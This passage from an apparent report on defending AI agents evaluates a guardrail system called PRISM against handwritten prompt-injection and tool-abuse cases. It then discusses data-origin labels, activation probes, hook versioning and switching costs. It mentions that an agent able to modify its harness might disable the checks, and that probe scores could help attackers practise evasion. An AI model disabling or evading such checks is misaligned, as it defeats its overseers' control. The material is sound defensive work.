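| Pattern rules only | 18 of 44 | 8 of 36 |
| Ten hooks | 20 of 44 | 7 of 36 |
| Ten hooks and a scanner that can consult a language model | 24 of 44 | 5 of 36 |
| Complete system, with fixed rules for tool use | 42 of 44 | 5 of 36 |

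The last step accounts for most of the improvement. It blocked 18 more attacks, which were all 18 cases of tool abuse in the test, such as a call from an unauthorized user. The hooks and the scanner had missed all of them, but a separate proxy caught them with fixed rules about who may call which tool.

The test was small and Li wrote the cases by hand, so 95% is probably higher than PRISM would achieve against real attackers. The scanner also caused long delays when it called a language model. The complete system took less than two milliseconds in the median case, but more than 15 seconds in one case in twenty.

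PRISM is limited by the hooks OpenClaw provides. If OpenClaw removed one, PRISM would lose the check that relies on it. Li expects that moving the design to another framework would take substantial work. The main plugin also runs inside OpenClaw's own process, so NVIDIA's objection applies: an agent able to modify its harness might disable the checks. Li recommends combining PRISM with isolation at a lower level. OpenShell could provide that isolation, and PRISM would supply the information about conversations and tool results that a runtime lacks.

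### Four changes that would keep more options open

Developers could make it easier to add defenses that today's hooks don't support. Some of the necessary work has begun.

| Change | What exists in late 2026 | Who would have to adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the origin of data | Experimental support in Microsoft's Agent Framework and GitHub's MCP server | Makers of tools and harnesses |
| Access to a model's internal state | Private probes at Anthropic and Google; a probe for one open model in vLLM and SGLang | Model providers and makers of the software that runs models |
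| Versioned extension points | Numbered releases of OpenShell and its hooks | Makers of runtimes and harnesses, and of the checks that attach to them |
| Shared conformance tests | A mature example for web firewall rules; apparently no general one for agent hooks | The same companies, with pressure from large customers |

MCP already has a metadata field that can carry origin labels, so the labels need a common vocabulary more than a new protocol. If the mail tool marks a number as "external" and the payment tool checks for "untrusted", the rule won't work. A basic standard would have to define the source, the level of trust, the permitted readers, a rule for combining labels, and a default for unlabeled data. Adoption will be slow at first because the labels are of little use until both tools support them. After that, each new tool that carries labels makes the system more useful to everyone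 else, so increasing returns could favor the stronger defense.

Providers could run an activation probe themselves and send customers its score instead of the activations. For a 1,000-token reply, one two-byte score per token would take up 2 kilobytes, compared with hundreds of megabytes for the activations. Providers might still refuse, because attackers could use the scores to practice evading the probe. A single yes or no for the whole reply would reveal less, but would also be less useful to the customer. Companies that run open models can use probes without a provider's agreement.

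A versioned extension point lets a runtime and a check establish which interface version they share. Runtimes can then add fields without breaking older checks, as long as those checks ignore fields they don't recognize. Developers often get this wrong, and runtimes could expose the mistake early by sending meaningless extra fields, as GREASE does for TLS.

Conformance tests would show whether a hook works as documented. Coraza was able to become an established replacement for ModSecurity partly because the Core Rule Set already had a test suite. A suite for agents might test six integration points for four failures each: a crash, a timeout, a malformed answer and an oversized message. These 24 basic tests would be a small project for any of the large companies involved. They would have caught several of the faults that developers have documented in current frameworks, such as rules that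 read only the start of a long request.

Such tests could also do harm if they specified too much about the defense. A suite that only sent text to a filter would reward text filters, much as the payment-card standard rewards equipment placed in front of a website. A better test would set up a working agent, send it a forged invoice and check where the money went. The supplier could then choose any defense that worked.

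Large customers are probably best placed to get these changes adopted. A software company gains little from supporting labels first, but has good reason to add them if a bank or government makes them a condition of purchase.

### Whether AI makes switching cheap

If AI agents can rewrite software quickly, lock-in may matter much less than it did for antivirus or web firewalls. A company could install whatever is available today and have an agent replace it later.

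The estimates for the invoice assistant give a rough idea of the size of this effect. A rule based on data origins would take one developer 19 to 36 days, including 11 to 21 to change the tools, the database and the harness. If AI removed 80% of that programming, the whole job would take 10 to 19 days, most of it spent agreeing on rules and testing them. The time needed to replace the classifier would fall from four or five days to a little over three, so the data-origin rule, which is the stronger defense, would still take several times as long. If AI also halved the testing for that rule, the rule would take 8 to 14 days.

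A recent migration shows that even a small team can leave an agent framework. Every, a software and media company, ran dozens of OpenClaw agents on rented machines. Its staff spent a lot of time repairing crashes and renewing expired logins, according to ClawBeat's *Why We Handed Our Agent’s Infrastructure to Anthropic* (2026). In October, Every replaced these agents with one shared agent on Claude Managed Agents, a service that Anthropic runs. ClawBeat's *Why We Replaced Personal Agents With One for the Whole Company* (2026) reports that Every also deleted more than 86,000 lines of code.

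This is evidence that staying can be more of a burden than leaving. It isn't good evidence about AI coding, because neither account gives how long the move took or how much of the work AI did. Every also changed its product during the move, so it didn't have to reproduce everything the old system did.

The move also made Every more dependent on one supplier. A company that runs OpenClaw on its own machines can add PRISM or put the whole agent in OpenShell, but once a provider runs the agent, the customer can attach defenses only where the provider allows it. Easier switching could therefore speed up moves to services that are harder to modify.

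AI may reduce the risk of switching more than it reduces the labor. Formal verification means writing a machine-checkable proof that a program has a stated property. Such proofs have been far too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. If AI agents can write the proofs, far more programs could have them.

A company choosing a new runtime could use proofs like these to rule out whole classes of failure before switching. A supervisor is a good candidate for proof because it should be small and everything else depends on it. OpenSSL's users might have changed libraries more readily after Heartbleed if a competitor had come with a proof that it couldn't leak memory that way.

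But each proof covers only a stated property, often with conditions. A proof might show that a program can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a certain size, but not cover larger inputs. A company that replaces its guardrails also needs the new system to make the right decisions about the company's messages and payments. Someone first has to write down what those decisions are. Much of the work in firewall migrations comes from old exceptions that nobody understands. An AI agent can find all these exceptions in an afternoon, but it may not be able to find out why someone added them.

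Coding agents also make it easier to keep an old interface. An agent that can convert a company's rules to a new format can just as easily write an adapter that lets a new engine read the old rules. Companies will often prefer the adapter because it changes less at once. But if the old format has no field for where an account number came from, the adapter can't pass that information to the new engine.
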